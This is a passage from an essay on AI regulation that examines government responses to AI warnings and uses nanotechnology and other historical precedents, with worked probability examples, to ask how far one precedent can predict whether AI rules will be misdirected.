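There is little evidence that concern about catastrophic AI risk has displaced action on present harms. In autumn 2025 California passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a separate law on companion chatbots, after suicides had drawn attention to the chatbots. Europe's record fits the critics' fear better, since it postponed its rules on hiring and lending software while keeping those on the most powerful models. But the same amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which already cause harm. In Washington, bills on catastrophic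 risk have stalled along with other AI bills.

### Warnings that governments ignore

Congress has been slow to respond to both claims and incidents. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, two representatives from different parties drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later, Parekh reports, neither it nor dozens of other AI safety proposals had advanced. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require "kill switches" for AI and couldn't find enough support.

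Trump called the danger a "hoax" in September, three months after his administration had forced two models off the market. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with systems such as facial recognition in mind, but didn't appoint the Act's scientific panel on advanced models until June 2026. Some authorities reacted quickly to Mythos. Within weeks, Britain's financial authorities issued a joint statement, Japan convened a task force and South Korea set up a security committee, according to the newsletter techieray. Such measures are quick to arrange and don't oblige developers to do anything.

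Delay in acting on warnings can do great harm. Maynard's collection draws on two European Environment Agency reports, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, with more than thirty case histories of warnings about new technologies. Governments missed some of the warnings and heeded others, and a few proved overblown. Asbestos is the most notorious case. A British factory inspector reported its harmful effects in 1898, but Britain did not finish banning it until 1999.

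Acting late can also make the eventual action worse. Days before the export controls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law that would let the government block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Congress had passed no such law. When officials decided they had an emergency, they used a letter designed to control exports, which imposed a licence requirement at once and required no public consultation. They didn't have to publish their evidence or explain why a similar model could stay on sale.

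## How much one precedent can predict

Most AI rules are too new for anyone to know whether they will prove misdirected, so some people look to nanotechnology, a case that has already played out. That is sensible, but one case should change a forecast less than people usually expect, and the size of the change depends on judgements the forecaster has to make.

### Choosing the cases

A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to predict a new one. An insurer predicting whether a 19-year-old driver will crash could look at other 19-year-olds, other owners of the same car or other people in the same town, and would get a different answer from each.

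AI fits into many groups too. Like nanotechnology, it has prompted enormous market forecasts and warnings of catastrophe. But AI is software, private companies pay for most of its development, and anyone with an account can try it, none of which was true of nanotechnology. No rule determines which group is right, so a forecaster may be tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, found signs of this in 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. The consultancy Accenture cited the internet as evidence that a basic technology "can serve everyone". Another report used the internet of the 1990s to argue for policies that favour growth. Ulnicane and colleagues point out that both omitted the internet's less attractive results, such as surveillance and unequal access. By contrast, a European Parliament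 document rejected earlier technologies like the internet and mobile phones even as a starting point for thinking about AI. These examples show that people choose convenient precedents, but not how often they do so.

Nanotechnology may also be unusual within its own group. Coenen reports Franz Seifert and Camilo Fautz's argument that hype surrounded nanotechnology from the beginning and was used to justify the programmes that funded it. By contrast, researchers had worked on AI for decades before the present boom, including through the British funding cuts that followed the Lighthill report.

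### A small calculation

Suppose there are only two possibilities: inflated claims lead to misdirected rules either 70% of the time or 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, and we start by thinking that each is equally likely. The chance that the next technology with inflated claims will get misdirected rules is then

(0.5 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 45%

Now suppose that nanotechnology fits the pattern. We would expect this more often if the true rate were 70%, so the probability of the higher rate goes up to

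(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ 0.45 ≈ 78%

and the forecast for the next case becomes

(0.78 × 0.7) + (0.22 × 0.2) ≈ 59%

If nanotechnology does not fit, the probability of the higher rate drops to about 27% and the forecast to about 34%. So even a clear result would move the forecast by only 11 to 14 percentage points.

Nanotechnology's result was unclear. The registers collected notifications about old pigments without testing them, while the EPA's nanotube reviews were well aimed. If the whole case seems equally likely to count as a fit or not, the forecast is halfway between 59% and 34%, at about 46%, which is almost exactly where it was before we looked at nanotechnology.

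The registers in France, Norway, Denmark and Belgium are closer to one case than to four, because these countries heard the same promises and acted within a few years of each other. Counting them as four separate fits would raise the forecast sharply, to almost 70%.

The forecast also depends on how similar AI is to nanotechnology and on the reader's starting beliefs. If there is only a 50% chance that AI follows the same pattern, and nanotechnology is otherwise no guide to AI, a clear fit raises the forecast from 45% to 52% instead of 59%. For a reader who initially thinks the lower rate is four times as likely as the higher one, a clear fit raises the forecast from 30% to 43%.

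To show that the inflated claims are to blame, we would also need to know how often governments write misdirected rules for technologies that nobody hyped. If they do so 45% of the time, AI rules may well be misdirected too, but the hype would have little to do with it.

### Comparing the two technologies

In 2021, Klaessig compared AI with nanotechnology and biotechnology, using driverless cars as his main example. He marked AI as "like" or "unlike" each technology on seven features. The last column of the table below compares his entries with events since then.

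| Feature | AI and nanotechnology | AI and biotechnology | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Like | Like | Holds: different laws define the regulated models differently |
| Promissory claims | Like | Unlike | Holds for predictions, but people can test models already on sale |
| Sources of invention and history | Unlike | Like | Holds: companies, more than governments, direct the work |
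| Evaluated as a process | Unlike | Like | Holds in part: compute thresholds depend on how a company made the model |
| Evaluated as products | Like | Like | Overtaken in part: unreleased models have also broken into other systems |
| Regulatory receptivity | Unlike | Unlike | Overtaken: the EU and three American states have AI laws |
| Creating new markets | Like | Unlike | Holds in part: chatbots are a new market, but much AI does existing work |

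In Klaessig's table, AI is "like" nanotechnology on four features and "like" biotechnology on four. Counting matches therefore gives no reason to prefer nanotechnology as the precedent, and biotechnology might suggest a different future, in which regulators accept the products and shoppers reject them. One of the matches is also uncertain, because Klaessig marks AI as like biotechnology in being evaluated as a process but says in his concluding remarks that neither technology offers guidance on this.

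The entry on regulatory receptivity matters most for predicting misdirected rules, but it is also the most outdated, because AI now has its own laws. In 2021, Klaessig was still asking whether the owner, the manufacturer, the software company or the local garage would be liable for a driverless car's crash. We can now compare nanotechnology and AI regulators directly. Both borrowed round numbers from earlier documents, but AI regulators can more easily test the product themselves.

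Driverless cars were a reasonable example of AI in 2021, but they are a poor example of the models that the new laws cover. Klaessig expected regulators to question AI much as they already question computer models that predict whether a chemical is toxic. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks that those models have a defined endpoint, meaning the thing the model predicts, and a defined range of cases in which the model works. A toxicity model can meet both criteria, and a driverless car might come close, but a general-purpose model that writes software, answers medical questions and proves theorems can't, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

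### Three lessons from one history

People who roughly agree on what happened to nanotechnology still disagree about what it teaches. Some take it as a warning against overreaction. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009), argue that regulators shouldn't put heavier burdens on a product just because its maker used a new technology. They think the EU did this to GM food.

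Their best nanotechnology example is Magic Nano, a bathroom cleaner that went on sale in Germany in 2006. Within days, dozens of people complained of injuries from inhaling it, and several went to hospital. Newspapers reported calls by activists for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. Then the German government announced that Magic Nano contained no nanotechnology, and interest faded, even though the product had still injured customers.

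This is a good example of reporters and campaigners caring more about a label than about a harm. It is weaker evidence about regulators, because Marchant and colleagues don't mention any rule that followed. The French register is better evidence of overreaction, since it imposed costs on firms that handled familiar pigments. Marchant and colleagues don't oppose all regulation. They say the public won't trust nanotechnology without an active government role, and that laws tend to fall behind new technologies. They suggest that any nanotechnology law include an expiry date or a compulsory review.

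Maynard and Dudley draw a more optimistic lesson in The Conversation. They argue that nanotechnology did well because its leaders brought in critics, social scientists and members of the public early, which led to partnerships, agreed standards and work through the OECD. They complained in 2023 that the White House, by contrast, was mostly consulting the heads of AI companies and that Senate hearings favoured technical experts.

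These efforts took place, and there was little of the feared public revolt. But Maynard and Dudley have no comparison case in which a similar technology was developed without such engagement, and quantum dots and lipid nanoparticles might have succeeded anyway. Maynard also helped lead the work he and Dudley praise, as co-chair of the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects.

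Klaessig is more sceptical about early engagement. He argues that social scientists who studied laboratories years before there were products tended to accept the NNI's hype. One group criticised the EPA's case-by-case review of carbon nanotubes as unsustainable, without realising that manufacturers bore most of the burden. Researchers at Arizona State University learned more by going closer to the market, where 19 interviews in the construction industry showed them that building codes would strongly affect whether builders adopted nanomaterials. If Klaessig is right, outsiders who want to influence AI might learn more from how a hospital decides whether to buy a system than from a laboratory's predictions.

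Others conclude that regulators did too little. Their best evidence is the poor response to the EPA's voluntary scheme and the gaps in companies' REACH registrations. This is strong evidence that regulators lacked information, but it isn't strong evidence that many people were hurt as a result.

These disagreements affect whether nanotechnology counts as a case of misdirected rules. It counts if regulators overreacted or if they did too little to prevent the harm, but not if early engagement kept the rules sensible. So two people could both raise their forecast of misdirected AI regulation to 59%, and one would then ask for fewer rules while the other asked for more.

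### Did a divided field do harm?

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, add a possible lesson about arguments inside a field. They worry that if people who focus on AI's present harms and people who focus on its long-term dangers fight in public, politicians may treat both camps as interest groups and listen to neither. They cite the 2003 debate between Drexler and Smalley, which they say left the public with "an oversimplified caricature" of nanotechnology.

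They make the modest claim that nanotechnology "arguably suffered" from its divisions and missed an opportunity to interest politicians in developing it responsibly. They don't identify any rule the quarrel made worse or any project it stopped. The quarrel was about assemblers, so it probably did little harm to the rules for nanomaterials.

Stix and Maas contrast this with two cases in which experts worked together. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. Scientists also worked together against missile defences and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Three cases chosen to illustrate a point can't show that unity usually helps, but the proposal that follows from them is sensible. People can support the same policy for different reasons, as countries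 did when they agreed on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Somebody worried about discrimination and somebody worried about extinction might both want AI companies to report serious incidents.

Genetic engineering also shows how much a precedent's score depends on the period it covers. Stix and Maas treat Asilomar as a success, while Marchant and colleagues treat the later rules on GM food as a failure. Both may be right about the period they assess, so a forecaster who counts genetic engineering as one case has to decide which part of its history to use.

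### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Collecting more cases is the obvious way to improve on a single precedent. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a risk that was small or didn't exist. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if officials had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave "high confidence", defined as at least 67%, that the suspected risk was absent.

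Only four cases passed, which is

4 ÷ 88 ≈ 4.5%

Two of the cases concerned food. One was about warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, and the other was about American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. In another case, officials had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to return.

The fourth was the American response to swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and committed $135 million to making the vaccine. About 40 million people out of 200 million received it. The epidemic never came, and the programme led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

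The other 84 cases included real risks, which made up about a third of the full list. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but an American government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce forests. Hansen and Tickner thought the evidence was still unsettled for another third, including mobile phones. Most of the rest were alarms that governments had never acted on, cases in which critics had looked at only one of several risks, or cases in which reducing one risk would have increased another.

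Hansen and Tickner searched for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and took most of their cases from a few critics of regulation, so the 4.5% is the share of complaints that held up, not the share of all precautionary rules that were mistaken. Critics may have missed some bad rules, and they had little reason to write about good ones.

It also depends on the unsettled cases. If half of those turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from four to about 19, or 21%. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a similar objection to an earlier version of the study, arguing that its criteria were questionable and that it labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Some of the classifications do seem generous. For example, Hansen and Tickner defend the halt in American nuclear construction partly by pointing to the high cost of nuclear electricity,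 which may be a good reason not to build a power station but isn't a health risk.

Even so, the review is decent evidence against the idea that most complaints about overregulation turn out to be right. It doesn't show which of the invented rates, 70% or 20%, is closer to the truth. Hansen and Tickner asked whether a risk was real, not whether a rule was well aimed. Some nanomaterials seem dangerous, so the French register would probably not count as a false alarm, even if it covered many harmless pigments. They also didn't choose their cases for inflated promises, and some, such as swine flu and the corn disease, weren't technologies.

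### What other technologies can add

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for the research organisation RAND, but didn't include nanotechnology. He chose the four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models, and also because they differ from one another. Cases selected this way are good for testing popular comparisons but can't give a reliable estimate of how often regulation goes wrong.

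Vermeer considers several precedents without choosing one. If dangerous AI requires expensive equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks an international system like the one for nuclear technology might work. If AI carries little risk, the internet's lighter governance might be enough. AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain might need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. So the right precedent depends on facts about AI that were still uncertain in 2024, and different AI systems might need different ones.

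His nuclear case also shows why warnings are hard to judge. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later gave them up. Kennedy may have exaggerated, or governments may have limited the spread by acting on his warning, most notably through the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Treating every failed prediction as hype would therefore mean dismissing some warnings that worked.

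Nuclear technology is probably the most popular precedent for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. The reviewed authors recognise the problems with using a single case. History happened only once, so nobody can check what would have happened under a different policy, and the surviving records may be biased. Nuclear technology and AI also differ in ways that matter for control. Several proposals treat advanced computer chips like uranium, for example, but chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and anybody who obtains a trained model can copy it.

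Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can still be useful even if the two don't behave alike, because people use precedents for more than prediction. The history of deterrence gives researchers terms for describing rivalry between countries. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, is a warning that a country will probably reject an agreement that seems to lock in a rival's lead. Other ambitious proposals are also easier to consider because governments seriously discussed this one.

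The same is true of nanotechnology. A legislator who knows about the French register can ask what officials will do with the reports that a new AI law requires, and whether anybody will test the models. Those are good questions even if nanotechnology is a poor guide to how often AI rules will go wrong.
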